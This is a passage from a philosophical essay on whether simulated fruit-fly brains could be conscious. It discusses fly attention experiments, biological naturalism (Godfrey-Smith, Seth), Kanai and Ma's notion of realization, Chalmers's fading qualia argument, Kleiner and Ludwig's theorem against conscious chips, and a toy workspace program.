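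*Competing visual flicker reveals attention-like rivalry in the fly brain* (van Swinderen, 2012) uses a method from research on human attention to study which of two objects a fly is attending to. Each object flickers at a different rate and produces brain activity at that rate, so researchers can tell the responses to the two objects apart. When flies in a flight simulator steered to keep an object in front of them, their brains responded more strongly to its flicker.

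*Oscillations in the central brain of Drosophila are phase locked to attended visual features* (Grabowska, Jeans and colleagues, 2020) compared the flicker tags with the fly's own beta rhythm, using recordings from the central complex. Flies usually prefer larger objects, and when a large and a small object appeared together, brain activity matched the large one's flicker more closely. The team then made the small object more attractive by using light to switch on a reward circuit in the fly's brain. The flies became more likely to attend to the small object, and their beta rhythm locked on to its flicker.

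Locking means that the peaks of the rhythm keep arriving at the same points in the flicker. Suppose an object flickers five times a second, or once every 200 milliseconds, and the fly's beta rhythm has a cycle of about 40 milliseconds. If the rhythm is locked, its peaks might arrive 10, 50, 90, 130 and 170 milliseconds after the start of every flicker. If it isn't, the peaks will drift, because the rhythm speeds up and slows down slightly. The beta rhythm is the fly's own, since nothing in the display flickers that fast. The summary of Grabowska's project at the DFG, Germany's research funding agency, compares this rhythm to the human beta rhythms that regulate attention to important things we see. Van De Poll and van Swinderen, in *Balancing Prediction and Surprise*, describe the reward circuit's effect a little differently, saying that it draws flies to novel objects whether or not they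 would normally find them attractive.

Godfrey-Smith is cautious about what these experiments show. The researchers changed the fly's attention by switching on a reward circuit, and the rhythm changed with it. They did not change the rhythm itself and measure the effect, as researchers did in the memory experiments in people, so the reward circuit could have caused both changes separately. A stronger test would be to drive the central complex at beta frequency in step with the less attractive object and see whether the fly turned towards it.

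Even a positive result would be about attention, which is not the same as experience. *Awareness and consciousness in humans and animals* reports that the 20 to 30 Hz response grew when researchers paired an object with the smell of banana. It suggests that the fly may have experienced the object, or that the response may reflect automatic sorting of stimuli into good and bad, using associations the fly evolved to learn. The experiments do show that an insect brain links large-scale rhythms to the selection of objects, as mammal brains do, although its anatomy is very different. This makes it less likely that the link is unique to the cortex.

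Godfrey-Smith reports another objection, from Block. Electric lights constantly expose our brains to flicker at various frequencies, which could disturb brain rhythms. If these rhythms mattered much to consciousness, we might expect the flicker to have obvious effects on experience. Strong strobe lights do make people see colours and patterns, but ordinary lighting doesn't, and the strobe effects could come from the firing of visual neurons. Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question but doesn't answer it.

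### Why the living fly is a better candidate than its copy

Under workspace theory, a crude forager with one slot in its program could be a better candidate for consciousness than a real fly. On Godfrey-Smith's view, the fly is the better candidate. A living fly senses and acts, and its brain of roughly 200,000 neurons has rhythms that accompany attention, so it meets his conditions well enough to be a serious candidate. Even the most faithful simulation of the same fly does not meet them, because calculating a rhythm does not give a computer that rhythm.

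The existing fly models lack even a simulated version of the rhythms. Shiu and colleagues' model lets neurons affect one another only through spikes, so it leaves out diffuse electrical influences. A more detailed program could divide each neuron into compartments, add ion channels, and calculate the voltage in the fluid around the cells. It might then produce a 25 Hz rhythm that locked on to a simulated object as a fly's does. For Godfrey-Smith, this would be useful evidence about how living flies work, but the rhythm would exist only in the calculated values. The processor's own electrical activity would follow its clock and the order of its instructions.

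He thinks signalling between neurons is the part of brain activity that engineers can most easily build physically into hardware. The spikes that Loihi 2's cores send each other may already be an example. He thinks the rhythms would require hardware in which the sizes and shapes of the parts affected how the rhythms kept going, with something like cell membranes at the nodes of the network. As far as he knows, no such machine exists. Such a machine wouldn't have to be fully alive, or necessarily be made of the same materials as a fly.

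Whether a machine's physical properties shape what it does also depends on how its designers use it. The physical quirks of Ye's FPGA don't affect its digital output. Seth describes work from the 1990s by Adrian Thompson, who let an evolutionary algorithm design circuits on the same general type of chip. Some relied on how close their components were to the power supply, and others worked only at certain room temperatures. Thompson tried to overcome the temperature dependence by evolving circuits in fridges set to different temperatures. His work shows that silicon circuits can depend on their physical layout in the way Godfrey-Smith thinks brains do, although such circuits are not conscious on his view.

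The case for *C. elegans* is less clear than for the fly. Godfrey-Smith notes that Hydra, a small relative of jellyfish with at most a few thousand neurons, has the relevant large-scale neural patterns, but he says he doesn't know whether nematodes do. If many simple animals have such rhythms, either the rhythms alone aren't enough for consciousness or jellyfish are conscious too. He answers that consciousness probably evolved gradually, with no sharp line between conscious and non-conscious animals. On this view, the worm might be a borderline case, but a simulation of it on an ordinary computer would still not be conscious.

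On Godfrey-Smith's view, unlike on workspace theory, evidence about living flies doesn't carry over to simulated ones. If a fly's attention were found to depend on its brain rhythms, the living fly would be a stronger candidate for consciousness on his view, but the simulated fly would not. The finding might even make the simulation a weaker candidate overall, because it would support his theory over computational theories.

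### Seth's account of life and prediction

Seth takes biological naturalism to mean that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. His account starts with predictive processing, a family of theories on which the brain constantly guesses the causes of its sensory signals and corrects its wrong guesses. He holds that the contents of experience are the brain's best guesses, including those about the inside of the body. The brain guesses at the state of the heart, gut or blood mainly to keep them within safe limits, and Seth thinks emotions and moods are what these guesses feel like. On his view, things feel good or bad because the brain is regulating a body that could die.

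The free energy principle, associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, puts guessing and regulating into one formula. Suppose a fly's model of itself expects its body to have enough sugar 80% of the time. An internal sensor reads "low" on 10% of occasions when there is enough and on 90% when there is too little. The model then gives a "low" reading a probability of 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, so its surprise, −ln 0.26, is about 1.35. The fly may be unable to calculate its surprise directly, but it can reduce a related quantity, free energy:

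F = Σ q(x) ln [q(x) / p(x, s)]

Here x is the state of the body (enough sugar or too little), s is the reading, p(x, s) is the probability the model gives to both together, and q(x) is the fly's current guess. F is never lower than the surprise. If the sensor reads "low" and the fly still guesses that it has an 80% chance of having enough sugar, F is 1.86. If it revises that chance to 31%, which is the best guess, F falls to 1.35. To lower F further, the fly must act. If it eats and the sensor reads "normal", F falls to 0.30 once it updates its guess. The expectation of having enough sugar is therefore both a belief and a target.

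A programmer could add this calculation to a simulated fly in a few lines, so prediction alone doesn't separate living things from programs. Seth adds that in an organism, regulation extends down to the chemistry of its cells. He cites work suggesting that neurons sometimes fire to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging chemicals, so their signals also help to maintain them. Living cells are autopoietic, meaning that they continually produce their own parts and maintain the boundary that separates them from their surroundings. Seth argues that the free energy a cell manages in its metabolism and the free energy in the formula are in some physical sense the same thing, although he acknowledges that the meaning of this claim is disputed.

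If a simulated fly starves, its sugar reading drops, its free energy rises, and the program may delete it. The processor uses roughly the same amount of electricity throughout, and feeding the fly would not keep the processor running. Even simulating every enzyme in every cell would not make the processor's operation depend on the fly's survival.

Seth's view has a modest and a stronger version, and only the stronger one rules out a conscious simulation. The modest version is that we can understand human consciousness only by considering that we are living things. Someone could accept this and still think a program would be conscious if it simulated the right kind of regulation. The stronger version, towards which he leans, is that consciousness depends on living material. If he is right, no amount of detail would make a simulation conscious. A new machine would be conscious only if it was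 in some relevant sense alive, though it would not need to contain carbon. A robot that had to find its own energy and protect its body would come closer to being alive than a desktop computer, but it would still not produce its own parts.

For Seth, being alive makes a fly a candidate for consciousness but isn't enough to make it conscious. He doesn't say what separates conscious organisms from the rest, except to suggest that not all life needs to combine signals from the body and the surroundings to guide action. A fly seems to combine them when it weighs its hunger against the smell of food.

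Cerebral organoids, small clusters of living brain cells grown in a dish, are a useful case for comparing Seth's and Godfrey-Smith's views. They have no body to regulate and usually no surroundings to sense. Seth considers them an interesting test case because consciousness might require living material but not a body. Godfrey-Smith warns that organoids may soon raise practical problems that today's computers don't. He also holds that consciousness requires a point of view, which would seem to count against an organoid that had rhythms but no senses.

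### Objections to Seth

Godfrey-Smith shares Seth's doubts about whether programs can be conscious, but rejects his argument from prediction. In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction* (2025), he accepts that prediction may explain a good deal about perception in complex animals, but objects to the more ambitious idea that action, too, exists to keep an animal's sensory input predictable. A male funnel-web spider can spend years ambushing prey from its den, and staying there would minimize surprise, but it must leave to find a mate. Evolution would favour males that took this risk over males that always chose the less surprising option.

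Corals are another example. Many release eggs and sperm into the sea in response to environmental cues, and the release works only if other corals do it at the same time. The coral never finds out whether it got the timing right, so a better-timed release can't make its later sensations more predictable. A fruit fly is in a similar position when she lays her eggs on a piece of fruit and leaves.

In his book *Being You*, Seth answered an older version of the spider argument by saying that living things must let some things change so that others can stay the same. Godfrey-Smith replies that reproduction isn't a matter of keeping anything the same. The spider in his den is in excellent physiological condition, but he leaves no offspring. Godfrey-Smith seems right about evolution. His reply doesn't refute biological naturalism, but it threatens Seth's argument from metabolism to experience. Without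 the claim that everything an organism does serves prediction, Seth would need another reason why cellular upkeep matters to what an animal feels.

Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that many of the properties Seth describes are unique to living things only for now. Engineers already use predictive processing in AI systems, some chips compute with continuous physical processes, and robots have bodies. Kleiner doubts there is any function that engineers could not, in theory, build into something we wouldn't call alive. A biological naturalist must therefore either risk counting near-future machines as alive or keep changing the required properties to ones that machines still lack.

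Kleiner proposes defining biological naturalism as the claim that no formal, mathematical description captures what makes organisms capable of experiences such as pain. Since engineers and programmers work from formal descriptions, nobody could then make a machine conscious by design. This would rule out consciousness in simulated flies at every level of detail. But equations can presumably describe the rhythms and networks that Godfrey-Smith has in mind. If these were the whole basis of consciousness, Kleiner's definition would make biological naturalism false, even though the simulated fly would still be unconscious. The definition would also prevent biological naturalists from ever stating their theory in full mathematical terms.

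Seth replied to the commentaries in *The Stuff Matters*, but his original article already answers part of Kleiner's objection. He accepts that apparently intrinsic properties of living matter may turn out to be functions at a finer scale. He says life would still matter because of the properties that lead us to call something alive. This answer is reasonable if he can say which properties those are, but he leaves the question of what counts as a living system for another time. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel (2026) makes a similar complaint about biological naturalists in general, including all four discussed here. He writes that it isn't always clear exactly what property animals have that computers lack, or why that property matters.

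Other critics think Seth's evidence supports the opposite conclusion. *Diverse Intelligence*, a commentary on his article, cites hybrids of evolved and engineered material, and unexpected abilities in very simple systems, to argue that we are very unlikely to find convincing limits on what can be conscious. Seth himself cites xenobots, small moving assemblages of frog cells, as a sign of how much potential living material has. A discussion on LessWrong, *contra anil seth on ai consciousness*, includes the argument that anyone who accepts the free energy principle should think conscious language models more likely. Against this kind of argument, Seth says that organisms minimise free energy through a continuous physical process, and that an algorithm is only an abstraction from it. But this answer relies on the disputed link between metabolism and inference, and a critic who rejects that link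 will see minimising free energy as only a calculation that a computer can also perform.

Seth also points out that everything we know to be conscious is alive. This is weak evidence that consciousness depends on life, because all the known examples have many other features in common, such as having evolved and having neurons. We can't tell from these examples which shared features matter, and until recently no non-living system was complex enough to be worth comparing.

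### What is impossible and what is only difficult

Campero and colleagues sorted 14 objections to consciousness in digital systems by how much each would prove. Degree 1 objections are to the claim that computation is what makes a system conscious, and they leave open whether a digital system could be conscious. If a degree 2 objection is right, practical difficulties make digital consciousness unlikely, and if a degree 3 objection is right, it is impossible. Campero and colleagues place the views of Godfrey-Smith and Seth under "biological complexity", with degree 2, and the free energy principle and theories based on autopoiesis under a separate heading, with degree 1.

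| Position | What has to be physically present | Program simulating every molecule | New hardware that isn't alive | Place in the classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searle | The causal powers of a brain, not specified | Not enough | Enough, if it had those powers | Unplaced, because his Chinese Room argument fits several categories |
| Block | Possibly, alternating electrical and chemical signals | Not enough, if the alternation must be physical | Perhaps, if its signals changed form | None |
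| Godfrey-Smith | A synapse-like network, large-scale rhythms, and a point of view | Not enough | Enough, with membrane-like parts | Degree 2 |
| Seth, strong version | Living material that maintains itself | Not enough | Not enough | Degree 2, with the free energy principle at degree 1 |

If Godfrey-Smith is right, degree 2 seems too low for a simulated fly. It fits the problem of an engineer trying to build a conscious artefact, who would need hardware that nobody has made but that Godfrey-Smith thinks may be possible. But no program can give an ordinary computer membranes, so on his view a simulated fly running on one can't be conscious. Campero and colleagues allow that people may disagree about where an objection belongs and that its place can change with the discussion. For simulated animals on conventional hardware, Godfrey-Smith's view and the strong version of Seth's both belong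 at degree 3.

McFadden's objection resembles Godfrey-Smith's, but the classification already gives it degree 3. McFadden thinks that consciousness resides in the brain's electromagnetic field, and he predicts that AI on conventional computers will never be conscious. He holds that because the field is a single thing, it can bind an object's colour, shape and position into a single experience. Godfrey-Smith relies on rhythmic movements of ions and their interaction with spikes, and he doesn't claim that the field itself is conscious.

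An argument by the philosopher Rosa Cao shows that a brain can be harder to build than to simulate. Nitric oxide carries signals in the brain by diffusing freely through cell membranes. An artificial neuron that replaced a living one would have to detect the gas at an enormous number of points, which makes a physical substitute very hard to build. A simulation could calculate the gas's concentration at each point, though this would take a lot of computation. Cao's argument is therefore a strong reason to doubt that engineers could replace a fly's neurons with silicon parts that did exactly the same job. It counts against consciousness in a simulated fly only if consciousness requires the gas to be physically present.

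Speed is an easier requirement to meet. Campero and colleagues assign degree 1 to the objection that physical time matters to consciousness but plays no part in the usual definition of computation. If the fly model had a 25 Hz rhythm, each cycle would take about 12 seconds on the conventional processor that Shiu and colleagues used and about 35 milliseconds on Ye's chip, compared with 40 milliseconds in a living fly. Someone who objected only to the pace could therefore accept the simulation on the chip and reject the one on the processor, although the neurons in both follow nearly the same equations.

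How much an objection would prove is also separate from how likely it is to be correct. Seth writes that his case "may well be wrong in the details, or wrong altogether". Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives the strong version of his view a 30% chance of being true. She should then think there is at least a 30% chance that the simulated fly cannot be conscious on any ordinary computer. Making the simulation more detailed would not reduce that 30%, because if the strong version is true, no amount of detail would make the simulation conscious on such a computer.

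## Whether running a brain's organisation on a computer reproduces it

People who doubt that a simulated fly could feel anything often compare it to a simulated storm, which makes nothing wet. If they are right, no amount of detail would make the simulation conscious. Global workspace theory and the higher-order theories imply that the comparison is wrong, because they treat consciousness as a kind of organisation that a running program can have. Biological naturalists accept the comparison for every program, and integrated information theory gives much the same answer for ordinary computers. This disagreement is separate from the question of whether living flies have a workspace or a reality monitor.

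Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, agree that a simulated storm doesn't get anyone outside the computer wet. But simulated water can float a simulated body and dissolve simulated salt, so some of what water does also happens inside the simulation. Calling something a simulation therefore doesn't tell us whether consciousness is like wetting a real floor, which simulated water can't do, or like floating a body, which it can do within the simulation.

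### Four relations between a machine and a fly

Kanai and Ma distinguish four relations that are conflated in the comparison with a storm. A machine externally simulates a fly if someone interprets the machine's states as states of a fly. For example, in the model of Shiu and colleagues, one number represents the voltage of MN9, the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis, because the researchers interpret it that way.

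To implement a computation, a machine must have physical states that correspond to the computation's states and change according to its rules, for all the relevant inputs and disturbances. A laptop running Shiu's model implements the model's equations, since stimulating the sugar neurons more strongly changes all the later numbers accordingly. A video of one run doesn't implement them, because it can only repeat what happened in that run.

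Intrinsic realization also requires the states to belong to the machine itself. Someone could invent a code under which the changing states of almost any object match those of a fly's brain, but the match would come from the code rather than the object. Kanai and Ma's test is to change a state and see whether this affects what the system does next. The numbers in the fly model seem to meet this test. If we overwrite a neuron's voltage with a value above the threshold, the program registers a spike and changes the input to every neuron that the cell contacts.

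Duplicating a brain means reproducing its physical make-up as well as its organisation. A duplicate of a fly's brain would have cells and membranes, so no computer simulation is one. Kanai and Ma think the storm objection mistakes this failure to duplicate the brain for a failure to realize its organisation. If consciousness depends on organisation, realization is the relation that matters.

The laptop plausibly realizes the organisation that Shiu's equations describe, but it may not realize the organisation of a fly, because the equations might be wrong about the fly.

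### Why matching inputs and outputs is too weak

In earlier work, Kanai and Ma counted two internal states as the same if they would lead to the same outputs for every possible series of future inputs. This removes the interpreter but ignores what happens inside the system. They now think it is too weak, and they show why with a machine that has two bits, x and y, and receives one input bit, u, at each step:

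x(next) = y

y(next) = x XOR u

XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The machine's output is x. If both bits start at 0 and the machine receives a single 1 followed by zeros, its output is 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, because the 1 keeps moving back and forth between the two bits.

Two very different machines can produce the same output as the original, so nobody could distinguish the three by their inputs and outputs alone. One is an "unfolded" circuit with a separate component for x and for y at every step, so signals run through it in one direction and it never uses a component twice. The other is a table that lists the right output for every possible history of inputs, which takes about two million entries for histories of up to 20 steps.

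We can tell the original machine, the unfolded circuit and the table apart by interfering with their insides. If we hold y at 1 from the step after the pulse arrives, the original machine's output becomes 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. The unfolded circuit has no single component that corresponds to y, so we would have to fix a different one at every step. The table may contain nothing that corresponds to y. Kanai and Ma leave it to theories of consciousness to settle whether a lasting component like y matters, but it would matter under a theory that requires loops of activity.

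Janelia's virtual fly, which learned its gait by imitation, has the same problem on a larger scale. It walks like a fly but has no taste neurons to silence.

### What realization requires of a fly model

Kanai and Ma's full condition is that we can pair the machine's states, inputs, interventions and measurements one-to-one with the animal's, so that four things hold. The machine must physically have states that cause one another, which a file containing a connectome does not. Its transitions must also match. If h translates a fly's state s into a machine state, and a is an intervention, then

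h(next state of the fly, given s and a) = next state of the machine, given h(s) and h(a)

Letting the fly's state change by one step and then translating it into a machine state gives the same result as translating it first and then running the machine for one step.

The machine must also match what would have happened under other interventions, both inside the system and in its behaviour. Finally, it needs a counterpart for whatever parts of the body and surroundings belong to the organisation. If a fly's consciousness depended on the loop between its brain and its legs, Eon Systems' simulated fly would fail this requirement, because separate controllers move its legs.

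Shiu and colleagues' light experiments amounted to a small test of this kind, in which activating a cell type was the intervention and the proboscis's movement was the measurement. The model got most cell types right but missed some, such as Phantom, and this was the only movement measured. A thorough test would record many other neurons after each intervention, and would probably find more mismatches, because the model lacks gap junctions and neuromodulators.

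| Candidate | Behaves like a fly | Responds like a fly to changes inside it | Realizes the fly's organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectome file | No | No, because nothing runs | No |
| Recording of one run | For that run only | No | No |
| Table of outputs for every input history | Yes | No, because it has no neurons to change | No |
| Shiu and colleagues' model | In part | In part | Not exactly, and perhaps not closely enough |
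| Perfectly faithful simulation on an ordinary computer | Yes | Yes, at the level of the program | Disputed |

Kanai and Ma add that the parts that would respond to an intervention must also be active in the actual run. They want to exclude cases like Olympia, a machine imagined by the philosopher Tim Maudlin, which replays one fixed run and has spare machinery that would operate only if the input were different. Their rule's implications for quiet neurons are less clear. If a simulator saves time by skipping every neuron that has received no input, the skipped entries are idle in that run and so might not count, although the same silent cells in a living fly are still maintaining their voltages.

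No machine will match a fly exactly, so Kanai and Ma also give an approximate version:

difference in experience ≤ L × difference in organisation

L is a constant. As a made-up example, if L is 3 and a model's organisation differs from the fly's by 0.1, their experiences differ by at most 0.3. Nobody knows how to measure either difference. The inequality is also an assumption, and it would be false if a tiny change in organisation could switch experience off.

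### Why the conclusion is conditional

Kanai and Ma prove that if consciousness depends only on organisation of this kind, any system that realizes a conscious animal's organisation is conscious in the same way. The proof takes a few lines, and they say that all the difficulty is in the assumption and the definition of realization. They don't claim that the assumption is true, or that any existing computer realizes a conscious animal's organisation.

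Their result mainly means that critics have to say what a simulation lacks, beyond objecting that "it's only a simulation". Godfrey-Smith names large-scale electrical rhythms, and Seth names the way living cells maintain themselves. Kanai and Ma accept that if consciousness depends on such features, an ordinary simulation without them would not be conscious, but they ask why those features should matter.

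Using integrated information theory, Findlay and colleagues found that a computer can simulate a network exactly without having its causal structure. Kanai and Ma object that an outside observer chose to treat the hardware's components as the units, and that a combination of components might be a better unit. But the theory already allows larger units, and its rule about shared circuits excludes a simulated neuron as a unit. Kanai and Ma's stronger objection is that the argument depends on the theory's exclusion rule, without which one system might be conscious at several scales.

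But they admit that they have no rule of their own for choosing the scale. Ye's compressed fly network, which kept the original's rhythm but not its exact spikes, has the same organisation as the original at one scale but not at another. Until someone says which scale matters, a defender of simulated consciousness can't show that a particular fly model has the right organisation.

### Chalmers's replacement argument

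Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argues for something close to the assumption that Kanai and Ma leave undefended. If a conscious system and another system have the same functional organisation "at a fine enough grain", he holds, they have the same experiences. Fine enough means fine enough to settle how the system would behave in any situation, and he thinks individual neurons are probably enough in a brain. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.) Shanahan's patient, whose neurons surgeons replace one by one, comes from the same family of thought experiments. Chalmers's version, the fading qualia argument, runs as follows:

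1. Suppose that a silicon copy of a person, with the same organisation, has no experience at all.
2. Surgeons could turn the person into the copy by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that does the same job, and the organisation would stay the same throughout.
3. Somewhere in the series, her experience must either stop suddenly or fade.
4. It is very unlikely to stop suddenly, because a single neuron, or even a few molecules, would then separate a rich experience from none. No known fundamental law of nature has jumps like that.
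5. If it fades, someone in the middle of the series sees a pale pink while she says, and judges, that she sees a bright red.
6. A rational conscious person with nothing wrong with her thinking is not so mistaken about her own experience.
7. So the silicon copy probably has experiences after all.

Searle imagined a way around the fifth step. The patient might realise in horror that she was going blind, but hear her own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that there is nowhere in her brain for this horror to be, because the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before and the chips only do the jobs of the neurons they replaced.

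The dancing qualia argument is about copies that have experiences of a different kind. Suppose the silicon copy sees blue where the person sees red. If surgeons replace a tenth of the brain at a time, at least one replacement must change the experience substantially. They could install that tenth as a backup circuit beside the original neurons, with a switch between the two. Each flip of the switch would change the apple in front of the patient from red to blue or back. But her organisation is the same either way, so she would notice nothing, even if she were paying full attention. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than fading. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, disagrees, because introspection might well miss a real change in experience if what reaches the front of the brain stays exactly the same. According to Mogensen (2025), in *How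 to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Chalmers has since come to regard the fading version as the stronger one.

Both versions end with a brain made of many chips, each acting directly on its neighbours, which isn't how a laptop simulates a fly. Chalmers connects the two with a further series of small steps, in which tiny people replace the chips. One by one they take over each other's jobs, keeping written records of each neuron's state, until one person does everything. Ye's fly simulation, in which neurons take turns on shared circuits, is most of the way along this series. Integrated information theorists would say that consciousness disappears somewhere along it, as in Cerullo's version with a single computer. Chalmers would ask them to describe the system's experience halfway along.

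Shiu's original simulation runs about 300 times more slowly than a fly's brain, which raises a small further difficulty. A circuit that slow could not work in a living brain, so surgeons couldn't switch it in and out. Chalmers answers that we could run the experiment on a slowed-down version of the whole system. The only remaining possibility would be that speed alone changes experience, which seems arbitrary to him.

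### No replacement is an exact duplicate

Godfrey-Smith rejects the second step of the fading argument. He thinks a system made of different material can be more or less similar in function to the original, but never a perfect functional duplicate. A process in the replacement might take a millisecond longer, or two parallel processes might be slightly less well synchronised. Each difference might not matter much, but it changes what the system does, and the differences add up as surgeons replace more neurons. The organisation therefore does not stay the same, and there is no reason to assume that the experience does. He credits the idea to Rosa Cao, who argues in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022) that what a part has to do limits what it can be made of, as her nitric oxide example illustrates.

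Godfrey-Smith reports Chalmers's answer that neurons are noisy, so the same operation never has exactly the same result twice, and its results fall within a band. An artificial neuron only has to produce a result within that band, since the original could have produced the same result. For a brain's abilities, Chalmers says, "a close approximation is as good as the real thing".

A replacement chip that stays within a neuron's normal variation can work for one operation but not necessarily for a long series of them. Suppose each neuron in a chain of 20 passes on its signal at a slightly random time, with a standard deviation of 1 millisecond, and each replacement chip is always 1 millisecond late. The neurons' random errors partly cancel out, so the standard deviation for the whole chain is only about 4.5 milliseconds. The chips' delays add up to 20 milliseconds, which real neurons would almost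 never produce. Chalmers could ask for better chips that copy both the average timing and the noise. Godfrey-Smith's other point, that neurons change as they work, is harder to meet. The rules they follow keep shifting with their own activity and with the rest of the body, and a good replacement would have to change in the same way. He counts this as one more functional difference between living and artificial systems.

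Godfrey-Smith seems to be right that the second step is never exactly true. But timing differences of a millisecond would not help the patient in the fifth step notice that she was seeing pink. Her experience would still have changed a great deal while her judgements hardly changed, and Chalmers can say that this is nearly as strange as her judgements not changing at all. To answer Chalmers, Godfrey-Smith has to hold that differences too small to disturb her judgements can greatly change her experience, which contradicts the inequality that Kanai and Ma assume.

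His point has more force against the fly models. The model of Shiu and colleagues has fixed synapses and uniform delays, so it is far from a duplicate of a fly's brain, and it gets some behaviour wrong. By Chalmers's own standard, his principle doesn't yet apply to it.

### Whether the argument begs the question

Ned Block thinks the replacement argument would fail even if the chips were perfect. He says that concluding from identical behaviour that experience couldn't have changed would beg the question, because the two sides disagree about whether experience depends only on organisation.

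The problem is clearest in the sixth step, where Chalmers says that nothing is wrong with the thinking of the patient who sees pink, because her brain has the same organisation as a healthy one. Block objects that someone whose introspection is completely wrong does have something wrong with her. Denying this requires assuming that organisation settles whether a mind is working properly. Mogensen agrees that Chalmers needs a better defence of this step, but thinks someone may find one, because the patient's situation is so odd. Chalmers claims only that his view is more plausible than the alternatives. Even so, we have only checked the introspection of rational beings whose brains are made entirely of neurons, and they are poor evidence about someone whose brain is half silicon.

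Mogensen's own reply is that the patient's experience might neither stop suddenly nor fade. Suppose an experience is a pattern of activity across a whole brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is a pattern of brain activity, since "brain" has no sharp boundary. In the middle of the series, there would be no fact about whether she has her original bright red experience, but she would definitely have no other, so she would not be seeing pink and calling it red. The reply assumes that consciousness has vague boundaries and depends on the brain's activity as a whole, and both assumptions are controversial.

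### Animals that cannot report their experience

Chalmers limits his claim about accurate judgements to conscious beings with "the appropriate conceptual sophistication". A fly almost certainly has no opinions about its own experiences. If its sensation of sugar faded as chips replaced its neurons, none of its judgements would become false, so the sixth step doesn't apply. The dancing qualia argument fails for flies for the same reason, since it wouldn't be strange for an animal that never notices what its experiences are like to miss a change in them.

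His remark that dogs experience colour less richly than we do, and that their visual systems also distinguish fewer colours, suggests a replacement for the missing step. If the richness of an animal's experience generally matches how finely it can tell things apart, then a fly that still told strong sugar from weak sugar while its experience of sweetness faded would break the pattern. This argument is much weaker than the one about people. People with blindsight can tell things apart without any experience of them, and we know that experience usually accompanies this ability mainly because people tell us.

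The replacement argument could still apply to flies indirectly. If it convinces us that organisation is what matters for consciousness in people, it would be strange for flies to be conscious on some other basis, such as the chemistry of their neurons. This seems to be the best way to apply the argument to simulated animals. The conclusion about flies is slightly less certain than the one about people, because the features that make people conscious might not be the ones that make flies conscious, if flies are. The argument also gives us no reason to think that living flies are conscious.

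### A theorem against consciousness on chips

Kleiner and Ludwig (2024), in *The case for neurons*, offer an argument that would rule out conscious simulations on ordinary chips, however detailed the model. They assume that consciousness is "dynamically relevant", meaning that a conscious system changes over time differently from how a theory that leaves out consciousness would predict. They compare consciousness to a heavy box in a car's boot, which changes how the car corners, whereas blue seats would not.

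Chip makers test a processor's design before they manufacture it, and then test the finished chip, to ensure that it does exactly what its computational specification says. If a simulated fly on such a chip were conscious, and its consciousness changed any of the computed values, the chip would depart from its specification, which the testing rules out. Its consciousness might instead change something at a lower level, such as how electrons move, while leaving every computed value the same. To deal with this case, Kleiner and Ludwig assume that whether an AI system is conscious depends only on what happens at the level of its computation and above. The same computation could take place with the electrons moving exactly as physics without consciousness predicts, so the fly would have to be conscious then as well. But by dynamical relevance, nothing conscious ever evolves exactly as physics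 without consciousness predicts. This is a contradiction, so the simulated fly isn't conscious.

Kleiner and Ludwig say they haven't shown that dynamical relevance is true. They find it plausible because experiments on consciousness only work if people's reports depend on what they experience, and because consciousness could hardly have been useful in evolution if it made no difference.

The assumption that consciousness is dynamically relevant is the weakest step, because their definition of relevance requires much more than these reasons support. They prove that if consciousness is dynamically relevant at one level of description, it is also relevant at every lower level, and for practical purposes they take the lowest theory to be quantum theory. A conscious fly's brain would therefore have to behave differently from what quantum theory predicts. Anyone who thinks that brains obey ordinary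 physics should reject the assumption, and can do so without thinking that consciousness is useless. If tasting sugar is a certain pattern of activity in the fly's brain, it helps cause the proboscis to lift without violating any law of physics.

Kleiner and Ludwig suggest that the neuronal version of workspace theory implies dynamical relevance, since a brain with a workspace processes information differently from one without. But their definition of dynamical relevance compares two predictions about the same brain, while this argument compares two different brains, both of which ordinary neuroscience can describe. They concede that the mathematics of integrated information theory doesn't satisfy the definition either, and suggest revising the mathematics.

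If the assumption were true, the theorem would cover the conventional processor that ran Shiu's model, and presumably also Loihi 2 and Ye's chip, which are digital. Kleiner and Ludwig argue that occasional faults wouldn't exempt a chip from the theorem, because faults are mostly random and the effects of consciousness should be systematic. The theorem doesn't cover living tissue, which nobody designs to a specification. It might not cover Adrian Thompson's evolved circuits either, since they relied on physical quirks of the chip that its digital specification leaves out.

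Suppose that conscious brains departed from standard physics, and that a programmer discovered the rule they followed and added it to a fly model. If the model then matched a living fly closely enough, Kanai and Ma's assumption would imply that the simulated fly was conscious. Kleiner and Ludwig's assumption would imply that it wasn't, because the chip running the model would still work exactly as specified.

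## Very simple programs that meet the theories' conditions

If Chalmers is right that a certain organisation is enough for consciousness, a simulated fly with that organisation would be conscious, and so would any other program that had it, however small. Workspace and higher-order theorists usually describe the organisation in a few sentences, and a program with a handful of units can fit the description. Most people doubt that such a program feels anything. If they are right, the description is incomplete, and a fly model that fits it might not be conscious either.

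### A workspace with six units

Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020), in *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness*, point out that two peripheral neurons and a small recurrent workspace would meet the conditions of global workspace theory. It takes only a few more units to make a working example. Imagine a program with a taste unit, a vision unit, a feeding unit, a leg unit and two workspace units. Workspace unit A stands for sugar and B for an approaching shadow, and each is either on (1) or off (0). At every step, the sensory units add feedback from the workspace to whatever stimulus is present:

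taste = sugar + A − B

vision = shadow + B − A

A then switches on if taste exceeds vision by more than 0.5, and B switches on if vision exceeds taste by more than 0.5. Each switches off otherwise. Both workspace units send their state to the other four units, which changes the activity of the sensory units. The program feeds if A is on and runs if B is on.

| Step | Sugar | Shadow | Taste unit | Vision unit | Workspace afterwards |
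|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | Empty |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | Sugar |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Sugar |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Sugar |
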